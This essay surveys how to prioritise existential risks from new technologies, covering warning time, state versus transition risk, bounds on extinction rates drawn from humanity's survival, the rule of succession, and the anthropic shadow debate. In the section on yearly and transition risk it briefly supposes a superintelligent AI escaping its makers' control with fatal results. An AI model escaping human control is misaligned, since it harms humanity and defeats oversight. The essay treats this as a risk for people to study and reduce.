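# Setting priorities among existential risks when new ones may arrive within a few years

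## New technologies as a source of existential risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. For nearly all of history, such risks came only from nature, such as asteroids, supervolcanoes and plagues. People added nuclear weapons in 1945, and researchers have since named several other technologies that might do comparable harm, including engineered pathogens and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). No society has been through one of these catastrophes, and some of the dangers could develop within a few years of the first serious warning. Governments, funders and scientists therefore have to decide what to work on, and how soon, with little experience.

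### Basic terms

The standard definition of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) distinguishes four ways for things to go permanently wrong. Humanity could die out early, survive but never reach an advanced stage of technology, reach that stage in a form that is flawed beyond repair, or reach it without such flaws and then ruin its prospects. In an interview with Andy Fitch, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gave two examples in which people survive: a collapse that damages the environment so badly that the survivors remain foragers forever, and a worldwide totalitarian regime that nobody can ever overthrow. By Bostrom's definition, a war that killed a tenth of the world's population but left the rest able to rebuild would be appalling but not an existential catastrophe.

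Natural risks, such as a large asteroid impact, originate outside human control, while anthropogenic risks, such as the escape of an engineered virus from a laboratory, come from human activity. Natural risk appears to be small. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate of less than one in 870,000 a year, and most writers think anthropogenic risk is now far greater. Ord dates the point when anthropogenic risk overtook natural risk to the first atomic bomb. In *The Precipice* (2020), he describes how smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war might threaten people far from any target. The smoke would rise too high for rain to wash it out, then darken and cool the Earth for years, ruining harvests everywhere.

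New technologies can create existential risks partly because their developers may not know how dangerous they are. In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020) classify the risks that a small group can trigger according to whether the group intended or foresaw the harm. A risk is malicious if the group intended the harm, an accident risk if the group foresaw the possibility but did not want it, and an unseen risk if the group had no idea the harm was possible. They think unseen risks are most plausible when a technology has no precedent. Nobody can prepare specifically for a danger that nobody has identified, so it matters a great deal how early someone identifies it.

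Warning time is the time between the first credible identification of a danger and the date it could cause a catastrophe. The asteroid 2024 YR4 is an example, though it is far too small to threaten humanity. According to the International Asteroid Warning Network's page *2024 YR4*, a telescope in Chile first recorded it on 27 December 2024, and a month later the chance that it would hit Earth on 22 December 2032 had passed 1 percent. Counting from the first observation, the warning time was five days short of eight years.

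Lead time is the time between deciding on a protective measure and having it in effect. NASA and its contractors generally take about five years to design, build and launch a large, reliable spacecraft, according to the magazine Aerospace America. That is less than the eight years of warning for asteroid 2024 YR4, but the spacecraft also has to reach the asteroid, and the decision has to be made early, while the evidence is still weak. Scientists quoted in the magazine thought it unlikely that they could give five years' notice of a highly probable impact. They therefore proposed building an interceptor in advance and storing it, so that most of the lead time has passed before any warning comes. Deciding early also increases the risk of responding to a false alarm. NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) reports that further observations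 had cut the chance of impact to 0.004 percent by late February 2025, so a mission begun that January would have proved unnecessary.

Protective measures fall into three groups, which Cotton-Barratt and colleagues treat as successive layers of defense. An engineered pandemic can illustrate all of them:

- Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting. Companies that synthesize DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences.
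- Response stops a catastrophe from becoming global. Health authorities can detect an outbreak early and contain it.
- Resilience lets humanity survive a catastrophe that has become global. Isolated, self-sufficient shelters can keep some people out of the pathogen's reach.

The boundaries between layers are loose, and some dangers skip a layer. A very large asteroid, for example, would do global damage at once, leaving almost no opportunity for response.

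### Yearly risk and transition risk

Nuclear arsenals pose some danger every year they exist. The chance that a false alarm or an escalating crisis ends in all-out war may be low in any one year, but the risk accumulates. If the chance of catastrophe is *h* each year, and the years are independent, the chance of getting through *n* years without one is (1 − *h*)^*n*. At one in a thousand a year, the chance of catastrophe is a little under 10 percent over a century and about 63 percent over a thousand years.

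Trammell and Aschenbrenner use the continuous version, in which the chance of survival is *e* raised to the power of minus the total hazard accumulated over time. Humanity therefore has some chance of lasting indefinitely only if that total is finite, which requires the yearly hazard to fall toward zero fast enough. A constant yearly risk, however small, eventually leads to catastrophe.

The first deployment of a powerful technology can carry a risk that lasts only a short time, unlike risks that accrue each year. Suppose the first AI system far more capable than its makers had a 10 percent chance of escaping their control with fatal results. The risk would be 10 percent whether they switched it on in 2030 or in 2060, provided nobody learned anything in between. A risk that comes with a single change is usually called a "step risk" or "transition risk", and one that accrues each year is called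 a "state risk". Bostrom seems to have been the first to distinguish the two systematically, in *Superintelligence* (2014), according to the EA Forum's entry *State vs. step risk*.

In a later paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares the choice facing humanity to that of a patient with severe heart disease. Without surgery, the patient runs a small risk of death every day, and that risk adds up. Surgery carries a much larger immediate risk, but a patient who survives it can expect to live many more years. The patient may reasonably wait for a better surgeon, but the daily risk continues in the meantime.

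A yearly risk gives people a standing reason to hurry, since each year of exposure they avoid lowers the total risk. Delaying a transition, by contrast, changes its risk only through what people do with the delay. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider a future with a series of risky technological experiments, each with a fixed chance of disaster. Running the experiments sooner does not change the overall probability of catastrophe, which falls only if people skip some of them or make them safer. Five such experiments at 5 percent each would carry a combined chance of disaster of about 23 percent.

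AI is the usual example of a transition risk, but it fits imperfectly. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, draws the risk as a spike around the creation of the first superintelligent system. The curve then goes flat, because either the catastrophe has happened or a well-behaved superintelligence can prevent all the others. This is a strong assumption. If such a system could not or did not remove the remaining dangers, yearly risks would continue to accrue. Bostrom uses a single moment of launch as a simplification, but allows that there may be only a gradual process of advances and deployments. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) goes further and contrasts the usual picture of one decisive event with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller harms build up over time.

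Engineered pathogens show how a risk from a transition can become one that builds up year by year. The discovery of how to make a dangerous virus happens once, but someone could use that knowledge in any later year, and more people can do so as the equipment gets cheaper. The EA Forum entry infers that most existential risk comes from transitions because most of it is anthropogenic. This inference therefore seems too quick, since nuclear war and the misuse of biology are both anthropogenic, and the risk from each builds up over the years.

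### The 2014 policy brief

Seven researchers at Oxford and Cambridge, Bostrom and Ord among them, set out the policy problem in the Future of Humanity Institute's *Unprecedented Technological Risks* (2014). Their model case was the atomic bomb, roughly a thousand times as destructive as earlier weapons and in use six years after Einstein's letter of warning to President Roosevelt. They expected trouble of similar size from four other technologies:

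- Synthetic biology, the design of new organisms, might combine high lethality, high infectiousness and a long incubation period in one pathogen. Each of these occurs in nature, but natural selection tends to limit how destructive a pathogen becomes.
- Geoengineering might let a single country alter the world's climate, for example by pumping sulphate particles into the atmosphere, with consequences that scientists understand poorly.
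- Distributed manufacturing, of which 3D printing is an early form, might let people make weapons outside the factories that governments can inspect.
- Artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can think and plan across all the domains that humans can, might give one country a decisive advantage over the rest, or do great damage by accident.

The brief said that these technologies might be harder to control than nuclear weapons, which require scarce uranium or plutonium. Parts of its list are now out of date. It described general AI as existing "only in very primitive forms", and it omitted mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules, which a large group of scientists warned about only in 2024.

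The central claim is that people cannot estimate the probability of risks like these from historical frequencies, or learn to handle the danger by trial and error. To illustrate the first point, Ord told Fitch that pinning down a probability of about 1 percent might take a thousand trials and ten or so bad outcomes. There can be no second trial after an existential catastrophe, so estimates have to rest on theory, indirect evidence and judgment, and the theory may be wrong.

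Bostrom shows how much the possibility of a mistaken analysis can matter. Suppose, for illustration, that an analysis puts the chance of some disaster at one in a billion, but there is one chance in a thousand that the analysis contains a serious mistake, in which case the true chance of disaster is one in a thousand. The overall probability is then about one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error. This is a reason to distrust very small estimates for new technologies, but not a reason to think the risk is large. Ord himself warned that institutions determined never to fail even once may overreach and cause a different kind of lasting harm.

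The brief estimates that technological catastrophes carry an expected loss of $200 billion a year, and concludes that insurance against them would be worth at least that much. It starts from a world product of $70 trillion a year and a discount rate of 3 percent, which make all future economic activity worth over $2,000 trillion today. It then assumes a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe over the century, or 0.1 percent a year, and a loss of one tenth of the $2,000 trillion if one occurs. The estimate depends heavily on the 10 percent figure, which comes from a poll of participants at a 2008 Oxford conference on global risks, who were not a random sample of informed people. A figure of 1 percent would reduce the expected loss to $20 billion a year. Either sum is large, so the uncertainty weakens the case for any particular budget more than the case for doing something.

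The Future of Humanity Institute gave four reasons why markets and governments have not already supplied protection if it is worth so much.

1. Safety from a global catastrophe is a global public good. Everyone benefits whether or not they paid, and even a large country captures only a small share of the value of its own efforts.
2. The risks are unprecedented, and attention usually follows disasters. In an ordinary market a few well-informed speculators can move the price of a risk that everyone else ignores. For a public good the governments concerned have to agree on what the risk is before they can share the cost of reducing it.
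3. Protection often means regulation, whose costs fall on a few firms and agencies while its benefits are spread thinly over everyone. When safety rules work, nothing visible happens, so the lobbying tends to come from one side.
4. Many of the people who stand to gain are not yet born and have no vote, and short election cycles give politicians little reason to act for them.

Only the second of these depends on the risk being new. The others apply equally to climate change, which has been hard to act on despite a long record of measurements. Better evidence would therefore remove only part of the obstacle to action.

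The brief's proposals had three aims. The first was to make bad outcomes less likely, for instance through United Nations guidance on openness between governments about dangerous new technology. The second was to respond better if bad outcomes did occur, by monitoring for new pathogens and developing general-purpose vaccines and antivirals. The third was to understand the risks better, beginning with an official review modeled on the Stern Review, the British government's study of the economics of climate change. The brief leaned toward research and general readiness because, in 2014, many of the risks seemed too distant and too poorly understood for confident action against any specific outcome. That advice assumes there will be time to use the findings.

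### Three questions

Whether the advice holds for a particular danger depends on three further questions. One is what we can infer from the fact that no man-made existential catastrophe has happened yet. Statistical inference from humanity's survival is relevant here, and so is the record of past technologies, though that record needs careful interpretation. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Managing existential risks from Emerging Technologies* raises the possibility that good governance held down the risks of the last two centuries, and that the most important risks have yet to appear.

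Another question is what people can still do when warning is short. Researchers can compare how much warning people had in historical cases with how long preparations took. They can also observe AI systems since 2025 to measure how fast a technology can outrun preparations, and use forecasts to estimate roughly when the next dangers might arrive.

The remaining question is how to divide effort between near and more distant dangers, among prevention, response and resilience, and between acting now and learning more first. The evidence on this is mostly formal models of allocation, which can show what follows from a given set of probabilities and costs, but those numbers have to come from the other two inquiries.

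## What humanity's survival so far shows about the yearly risk

Humanity has lasted at least 200,000 years, which puts a low upper limit on the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes. If that risk had been one in a hundred, the chance of surviving even the first 2,000 years would have been about two in a billion. Humanity's survival is far less informative about the risk from technologies that are only a few years or decades old. Some writers think it shows nothing about extinction risk at all, because people can only ever look back on a history that they survived.

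### A ceiling on natural risk

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) estimate in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* that natural extinction risk is below one in 870,000 a year. They assume that natural hazards would cause human extinction at a constant rate *m*, so the chance that humanity lasts at least *t* years is *e*^(−*mt*). At rates this low, *m* nearly equals the yearly probability of extinction.

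With *t* set at 200,000 years, roughly the age of the modern human fossils found in Ethiopia, the formula gives the probability that humanity would have survived this long at each rate. Statisticians call this the likelihood of the rate. The paper's baseline rate of one in 100 million a year has a likelihood of 0.998. Rates above one in 14,000 have a likelihood of about one in a million or less, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues treat them as almost impossible. A looser standard is to discard any rate with a likelihood below one in ten. Solving *e*^(−*mt*) = 1/10 gives *m* = 2.303/*t*, which for 200,000 years is one in 87,000.

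Doubling the length of humanity's survival record halves the ceiling on the yearly risk. Dating our species from a 315,000-year-old fossil found in Morocco lowers the ceiling to one in 137,000 by the one-in-ten standard. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, lowers it to one in 870,000, but this figure holds only if earlier human species faced much the same natural risks as ours.

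Turning a likelihood into a probability requires a prior, which is an opinion about the rate held before looking at the record. A likelihood of one in ten therefore does not mean there is a one-in-ten chance that the rate is that high. Someone with strong reasons to expect a high rate could reasonably still expect it after evidence of ten to one against, but hardly after evidence of a million to one.

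If the rate varied, the same calculation limits its average. More importantly, the ceiling covers only risks that have stayed the same or fallen. Air travel, for example, could make a natural disease more dangerous than it was for our ancestors. The paper's figures still help a little here. If natural disease now carried a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of extinction, modern conditions would have to have multiplied the old risk by at least 14, or by at least 870 if the two-million-year record is the right one.

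Other species provide a check that does not depend on our own survival. The paper's highest estimate for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about one in 560,000 a year. The typical human species in the fossil record lasted 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the record, and the 18 known mass extinctions average one every 30 million years. All of these imply a yearly risk below one in 87,000. By one estimate, volcanic eruptions that eject over 1,000 cubic kilometers of material are more frequent, at one every 17,000 years. Most of them are probably not fatal to our species, since people in South Africa thrived both before and after the worst eruption of the past two million years.

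### The same formula with a short record

For a man-made risk, *t* runs from when the danger began. The rates may be large here, so the yearly probability must be calculated as 1 − *e*^(−*m*). The calculation is otherwise the same.

| Record | Length in years | Yearly risks excluded at one in ten | Yearly risks excluded at one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genus *Homo* | 2 million | above 1 in 870,000 | above 1 in 140,000 |
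| *Homo sapiens* | 200,000 | above 1 in 87,000 | above 1 in 14,000 |
| Nuclear weapons | 81 | above 2.8% | above 16% |
| A technology two years old | 2 | above 68% | above 99.9% |

A yearly risk of 2.8 percent would mean a 94 percent chance of catastrophe per century, so an upper limit that high is not very reassuring. The nuclear record also can't distinguish between the values that people actually argue about. The chance of 81 years without a catastrophe is 92 percent if the yearly risk is one in a thousand and 99 percent if it is one in ten thousand, so the record favors the lower figure by less than 1.08 to 1. Excluding yearly risks above one in a thousand would take about 2,300 years without a catastrophe, even by the looser standard.

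These ceilings also apply only to the average yearly risk. In the first years after 1945 only one country had nuclear weapons, and it had few, so those years are weak evidence about the danger from the much larger arsenals that came later. The problem is worse for a technology that improves every few months, since most of its record comes from versions less capable than the current one.

Breaking the risk into stages can give a lower ceiling than survival alone. There has been no all-out nuclear war since 1945, so the 2.8 percent ceiling applies to such a war as well as to extinction. If one nuclear war in a thousand would kill everyone, as Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suppose for illustration, the ceiling on extinction from nuclear war would be about one in 36,000 a year. However, the one in a thousand is a guess with no historical record behind it, and the result is only as reliable as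 that guess. The paper combines the same guess with President Kennedy's remark that the chance of war during the Cuban Missile Crisis was between one in three and even. On those figures, the extinction risk for 1962 alone was more than four times the paper's most cautious ceiling on natural risk.

### The rule of succession

Forecasters who want a single probability rather than a ceiling often use the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced in the eighteenth century. If an event has had *T* opportunities to happen and has happened *S* times, the rule puts its chance at the next opportunity at (*S* + 1)/(*T* + 2). The derivation treats every possible chance between 0 and 1 as equally probable, updates on the record, and takes the mean of the resulting distribution. In effect, the rule adds one imaginary occurrence and one imaginary non-occurrence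 to the record.

If each year counts as one opportunity for extinction, 81 years without a nuclear extinction give a chance of 1 in 83, or 1.2 percent, that one happens in the next year. For a new technology that has gone two years without causing extinction, the same calculation gives a chance of 1 in 4.

But treating each year as one opportunity, or trial, is arbitrary. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) illustrates the difficulty with two seismologists, Ada and Byron, who have watched a region for ten years without an earthquake. Ada counts the decade as a single trial, so the rule gives her a 2/3 chance that the next decade will also be quiet. Byron counts ten yearly trials and multiplies the chances of ten more quiet years, from 11/12 × 12/13 through 20/21, to get 11/21, or about 52 percent. Dividing the decade into *N* equal trials gives a chance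 of (*N* + 1)/(2*N* + 1), which falls toward one half as the trials get shorter.

Ada and Byron disagree because they unknowingly started with different priors. Before the first observation, Ada's method gave an even chance of a quiet decade, while Byron's gave an even chance of a quiet first year, which implies only a 1 in 11 chance of a quiet decade.

Sevilla and Erdil make the estimate independent of the time unit by letting the number of trials grow without limit. If nothing has happened in *T* years, the chance that nothing happens in the next *t* years becomes 1/(1 + *t*/*T*). This depends only on the ratio of the two periods, so measuring them in days or decades gives the same answer. For a technology that has gone two years without a catastrophe, the chance of a first one in the coming year is 1 in 3, compared with 1 in 4 when each year counts as one trial. For nuclear weapons, the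 chance of a first catastrophe in the coming century is 55 percent.

The formula gives 55 percent for anything that has not happened since 1945, however far-fetched, so that figure should not be taken as the chance that nuclear weapons will cause human extinction this century. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* points out that the rule tends to overstate the chance of unprecedented events, because it starts by giving them a 50 percent chance of happening in the first period. Sevilla and Erdil expect their own version to do badly when the record is short and there is good reason to expect a long wait before the event, which may well be the case for a dangerous new technology.

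The choice of prior matters much more when the record is short. Suppose a forecaster starts with a chance of 1 in 1,000 for the first year, instead of the 1 in 2 that Laplace's rule gives, and updates in the same way, so that the estimate after *n* quiet years is 1/(1,000 + *n*). After 200,000 quiet years, this forecaster's estimate is 1 in 201,000 and Laplace's rule gives 1 in 200,002, which is nearly the same. After 81 years, the estimates are 1 in 1,081 and 1 in 83. After two years, they are 1 in 1,002 and 1 in 4, and almost all of that difference was there before any quiet years were counted.

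### The argument that survivors see a biased sample

The calculations so far have taken humanity's survival record at face value. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, argued that this gives a false sense of security, because any observer must live on a planet that has survived. They were responding to the fear that a particle collider at Brookhaven, in the United States, might destroy the Earth, for example by tipping the vacuum of space into a lower energy state. Physicists had answered that cosmic rays cause more violent collisions all the time, and that the Earth has survived them for billions of years. But even if such events sterilized the typical region of space every 10,000 years, the only people left to consider the question would be those whose region had been lucky. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, note that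 the collider had already been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out this gap in its safety report.

Tegmark and Bostrom avoided this problem by using the Earth's age as evidence. If sterilizing events were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before destruction reached their region. The Earth formed late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Using models of planet formation, they calculated that the average time between such events is at least 2.5 billion years at 95 percent confidence, and at least 1.1 billion at 99.9 percent. Since natural particle collisions outnumber those in colliders by at least a thousand to one, they put the collider risk below one in a trillion a year.

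*Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* objects that the conclusion does not follow, because most of the imagined catastrophes would not behave as the calculation requires. Hostile robots, for example, would more plausibly colonize existing planets than wait for aeons near a place where one might form. The objection is weaker against the extended version of Tegmark and Bostrom's paper, which needs the argument from the Earth's age only for vacuum decay. In any case, Tegmark and Bostrom say that their limit does not cover disasters that require new technology, such as nuclear war or engineered microbes.

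*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) extended the worry to natural hazards in general. The anthropic shadow is the set of past catastrophes that nobody could find in our history because they would have prevented our existence. In the paper's simplest model, a catastrophe happens in some past period with probability *P*, and humanity survives it with probability *Q*. Among histories in which humanity survives, the share with a catastrophe is *PQ*/(1 − *P* + *PQ*). If *P* is 0.5 and *Q* is 0.1, that share is 1/11, so the true probability of a catastrophe is 5.5 times the frequency that survivors would typically find.

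The ratio grows without limit as *Q* approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people "should have no confidence" in estimates based on history for events that would certainly kill everyone. They expect the bias to affect estimates for asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, nearby stellar explosions and very large solar flares, to the extent that those estimates rely on traces left on Earth. Observations from elsewhere can reduce the bias. For instance, astronomers can count stellar explosions in distant galaxies, which never threatened our ancestors.

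### How far the bias could move the ceiling

If the survival record is worthless in this way, the 2019 ceiling goes with it. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore tried to measure the damage. They suppose that after *Homo sapiens* appears, something more has to happen before anyone can study the species' past, such as the development of language, writing or science. They then recalculate the likelihood of each extinction rate on the condition that this step came before extinction, and do so under four assumptions about its timing:

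- The step has the same chance of happening every year.
- The chance rises over time, perhaps because the population grows.
- Several steps have to happen one after another.
- The step always takes a fixed number of years.

Under the first assumption, the corrected likelihood never exceeds *e*^(−*mt*)(1 + *mt*), however slow the step is on average. In the worst case, the one-in-ten ceiling rises from one in 87,000 to about one in 53,000, and the one-in-a-million ceiling rises from one in 14,000 to about one in 12,000.

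If the extinction rate were high, even the species that survived long enough to develop science would usually have short histories. Suppose extinction typically comes within 1,000 years, while developing science takes a million years on average. A few species would develop science anyway, but nearly all of them would do so early, after about 1,000 years. Humans have existed for 200,000 years, which is still strong evidence against such a high rate.

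Rising chances and multiple steps give similar results when the rise is gentle or the steps are few. With two steps and the same extinction rate, survivors would typically have a past of about 2,000 years. A very steep rise or a long series of steps makes an early arrival almost impossible, and the model approaches the fourth assumption, where the bias can be total. If science takes exactly 200,000 years to develop, every species that develops it has lasted at least that long, whatever the extinction rate, so the corrected likelihood is the same for all rates.

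Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find a fixed period implausible. At an average rate of one extinction every 10,000 years, the chance of lasting 200,000 years is *e*^(−20), or about one in 485 million (the paper gives one in 200 million, which does not affect the argument). Anyone who attributes our survival to that much luck must hold that an earlier start to science would have required even more. The archaeological record suggests otherwise. Some African groups were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behavior became widespread in Europe and western Asia. This evidence is indirect, because making art is far from being able to date fossils, but it does count against a fixed period.

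### Thomas's reply

The philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that there is nothing to correct, because people should base their beliefs on the evidence they have, even when they could not have had different evidence.

Thomas's main example, Supervolcano, is similar to the model of Ćirković and colleagues. Each generation has one person. Before each generation, an eruption happens with chance *P*, and life survives each eruption with a known chance *Q*. Jack, who lives many generations in, examines the rocks and finds how often eruptions have happened. Thomas claims that if the record is long enough, Jack should become confident that *P* is close to the observed frequency, just as someone who flips a coin many times becomes confident about its bias.

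Suppose Jack lives in the tenth generation, the rocks show one eruption, and each eruption had an even chance of ending life. He wants to compare an eruption chance of 0.1 per generation with one of 0.5.

| | If the chance is 0.1 | If the chance is 0.5 | Odds in favor of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life survives ten generations | 0.599 | 0.056 | 10.6 to 1 |
| One eruption, given that life survives | 0.324 | 0.087 | 3.7 to 1 |
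| Life survives and there is one eruption | 0.194 | 0.0049 | 40 to 1 |
| One eruption, if eruptions were harmless | 0.387 | 0.0098 | 40 to 1 |

The second row shows the anthropic shadow. Even if eruptions are frequent, the histories that still contain people tend to be those with few eruptions, so a quiet record is only weak evidence against the higher figure. Someone who considered only histories in which people survive would stop at odds of 3.7 to 1 in favor of the lower figure. But survival is much more probable if eruptions are rare, which multiplies the odds by 10.6, to about 40 to 1. A geologist who never thought about selection effects would get the same answer, because one eruption has a one-half chance of sparing everyone whatever the value of *P*, so that factor drops out of the comparison.

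According to Thomas, the factor of 5.5 is the correct answer to a different question. If Jack already knew that *P* was 0.5 and *Q* was 0.1, he should expect to find eruptions in only about one generation in eleven. But if he finds one eruption in eleven generations, he should not therefore conclude that *P* is 0.5. His full evidence favors a *P* of 1/11 over 0.5 by about 72 to 1. Thomas compares the mistake to base-rate neglect in medicine, where a doctor looks only at a test result and forgets how common the disease is.

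For events that nobody could survive, Ćirković and colleagues rely on an intuition that Thomas tests with a fishing net. A net with six-inch holes brings up only large fish, so the fisher learns nothing from the catch about the small fish in the pond. But if the net's maker designed it to catch every fish in that pond, the size of the holes is good evidence that the pond has no small fish. The fisher could not have caught a small fish in either case, so that fact alone cannot determine what the catch is evidence for. Likewise, Jack could never have found a fatal eruption in his past, but the large number of generations so far is still evidence that fatal eruptions are rare.

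Thomas then adds Jill, a Martian whose existence does not depend on what happens on Earth. She could have found a fatal eruption in the Earth's past, so her evidence has no anthropic shadow. She and Jack can share everything they know about geology and history. They would then differ only in that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, and it is hard to see how either fact could bear on how often eruptions happen. So if Jill can learn from the Earth's long survival, Jack can too.

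The argument removes the correction in all four of the 2019 paper's models. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues took it as given that humans became able to study their past before going extinct, and asked what the length of the record adds. Thomas objects that reaching that point is already evidence of a low extinction rate. The evidence also includes the fact that humans have reached it by now. When the calculation includes both facts, the likelihood is *e*^(−*mt*) multiplied by a number that does not depend on *m*, so the original ceiling returns unchanged. This holds even if science always takes 200,000 years to develop, because surviving that long would still have been improbable at a high extinction rate. Applying the same argument to Tegmark and Bostrom's problem raises the minimum average time between sterilizing events from 2.5 billion to about 4.5 billion years, at the same level of confidence.

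### Which observers to count

Treating survival as no evidence at all about risk leads to bad decisions. *We live in the luckiest timeline*, a blog post, takes this view, arguing that we can draw "basically zero insight" about existential risks from having escaped them, since we are only ever alive in the worlds that escaped. Suppose a traveler has to cross a river twice. One ferry sinks on nine crossings out of ten and the other on one out of ten, and nobody knows which is which. A traveler who picks a ferry at random and survives should take the same one back. Before the first crossing, planning to stay with the same ferry gives a 41 percent chance of surviving both trips, and planning to switch gives 9 percent. A traveler who thought that survival carried no information would see no reason to prefer either plan.

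There is a better version of the opposing view, and it depends on which observers to count. Suppose the universe contains a great many planets like ours, each of which goes through one dangerous period. If the danger is high, 1 percent of them survive it, and if it is low, 90 percent do. For simplicity, let each planet have the same number of people before the period as after it, provided that it survives. People who find themselves on the far side might treat themselves as a random draw from some group of observers, but they have to choose the group:

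- If the group contains only people who live after the danger, everyone in it has survived on either hypothesis. Survival is no evidence at all, and the anthropic shadow is complete.
- If the group contains everyone who lives before or after, about 1 percent of them find themselves after the danger when it is high, and 47 percent when it is low. Survival favors low danger by about 48 to 1.
- If the calculation simply asks how probable it was that one given planet would survive, the answer is 90 to 1.

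The complete shadow therefore requires comparing ourselves with a narrow group of observers, and outside a model it is unclear how to choose that group. People on Earth could compare themselves with observers whose planets are the same age, or with those whose science began equally long ago. The wider group gives a smaller factor than the single-planet calculation because low danger means more people in total, which makes any one position in history less probable. The doomsday argument uses the same reasoning. It concludes that we should expect humanity to end sooner than we otherwise would, because our place in history would be unusually early if a vast number of people were still to come.

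Thomas acknowledges that his argument relies on a contested premise, that people who know who and where they are should expect chance events in line with the known chances. A rival view applies that rule to someone who does not yet know which person they are. On that view, learning "I am Jack" favors worlds with few people. Since eruptions affect how many people there are, Jack's estimate of *P* would no longer match that of someone flipping a coin. But Jill's estimate would shift in the same way, so the disagreement is about how the number of people bears on the odds and gives no special role to the catastrophes missing from Jack's past.

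Others doubt that observers need special treatment. Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, takes a well-known puzzle in which three people receive emeralds in one century and 5,000 receive them in a later one. A person with an emerald who does not know the date should apparently bet on the later century, at odds of 5,000 to 3. Burock replaces the people with green balls from a small group and a large one, and the reasoning is the same. He argues that such puzzles are hard because nobody has specified how the sample arose, a problem statisticians also meet with ordinary objects. On this view, further study of craters or fossils cannot settle the dispute about the anthropic shadow, because the missing premise is about sampling.

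Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) are more optimistic in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, the most recent attempt at a general method. They propose that people use all their evidence, including the fact that they exist, and also treat themselves as a draw from a wider group. In their example, Alice was born in Wales and knows nothing about the populations of Wales and the United States. Her birthplace should raise her probability that Wales has the larger population from 1/2 to 3/4. Widening the group to all of the United Kingdom and North America changes the formula but should not change her conclusion. They argue that this holds generally, provided the group is large enough for the question, though they leave the formal theory to later work. By that standard, a group of only survivors looks too small for a question about the chance of surviving.

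### What the dispute means for a new technology

On balance, Thomas's argument about natural risk is more convincing. The complete shadow requires a choice of observers that is hard to justify, and the ferry example suggests that people who acted on it would do worse. If he is wrong, we could lose a lot of evidence. A 200,000-year survival record favors a yearly risk of one in 100 million over one in 14,000 by more than a million to one, and a complete shadow would cancel all of that evidence.

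For nuclear weapons, an anthropic shadow can remove much less evidence. Taken at face value, 81 years without a catastrophe favor a yearly risk of 0.1 percent over one of 1 percent by 2.1 to 1. With a complete shadow, survival would favor neither, so the dispute over the shadow changes this comparison by a factor of about two at most. For a technology with a two-year record, the same comparison gives only 1.02 to 1 at face value, and even a yearly risk of 10 percent is disfavored relative to 0.1 percent by only 1.2 to 1. Forecasters' priors can easily differ by a factor of a hundred, so for such a technology the dispute hardly matters.

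The anthropic shadow also applies only to catastrophes that leave no one alive to observe them. Many people would survive to notice a permanent worldwide dictatorship, for example. On either view of the bias, the absence of such a dictatorship so far is ordinary evidence about how likely new technologies are to cause one, and this evidence covers the same few years.

If survivors' evidence is unbiased, two years without catastrophe rule out only yearly risks above 68 percent, and ten years rule out only those above 21 percent. If the bias is complete, the record rules out no level of risk. In either case, anyone who thinks the yearly risk from a new technology is one in a thousand, or one in twenty, must have other reasons, such as how the technology could do harm, how close it has come to doing so, or how earlier technologies turned out.

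## What the record of past technologies shows about the next one

A new technology has only a few years of history, but it has many predecessors. None of the plow, gunpowder, the steam engine, plastics or the internet has caused an existential catastrophe. If each technology counts as one trial, every trial so far has ended without such a catastrophe, which seems a good reason to expect that the next technology won't cause one either.

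### Steinhardt's catastrophe rates

In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* (2023), Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at Berkeley, combined Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labor, and divided each death toll by the world population when the event began. He found 85 events that killed at least 0.1 percent of humanity. His strict definition of a catastrophe requires at least 1 percent of humanity to die in less than a decade, and 17 events meet it: eight famines, five wars and four epidemics.

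Eleven of the 17 events that killed over 1 percent of humanity have happened since 1500, a rate of about 2 percent a year. Above that threshold, frequency falls roughly in proportion to severity, so events that kill 10 percent of humanity should come a tenth as often, at 0.2 percent a year. That is about a 5 percent chance over 25 years. The rates are rough because older records are thinner and their numbers often involve guesswork.

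The data also concern events far short of extinction. If the same proportion held up to human extinction, the yearly rate of extinction would be one in 5,000, and humanity's chance of lasting 200,000 years would have been about four in a billion billion. The pattern must therefore fail at some scale beyond the events in the data.

Steinhardt looked at technological disasters as well, but their death tolls were much smaller. He concludes that the mere presence of new technology cannot lift the risk far above the base rate, since people have developed many technologies and none has caused a catastrophe by his definition. A forecaster should look instead for technologies that share features with past causes of mass death. He sorts those causes into three main groups:

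- natural events that are large from the start, such as changes in climate
- self-replicating organisms that their victims have not adapted to, such as new pathogens
- coordinated groups of people seeking resources, land or power

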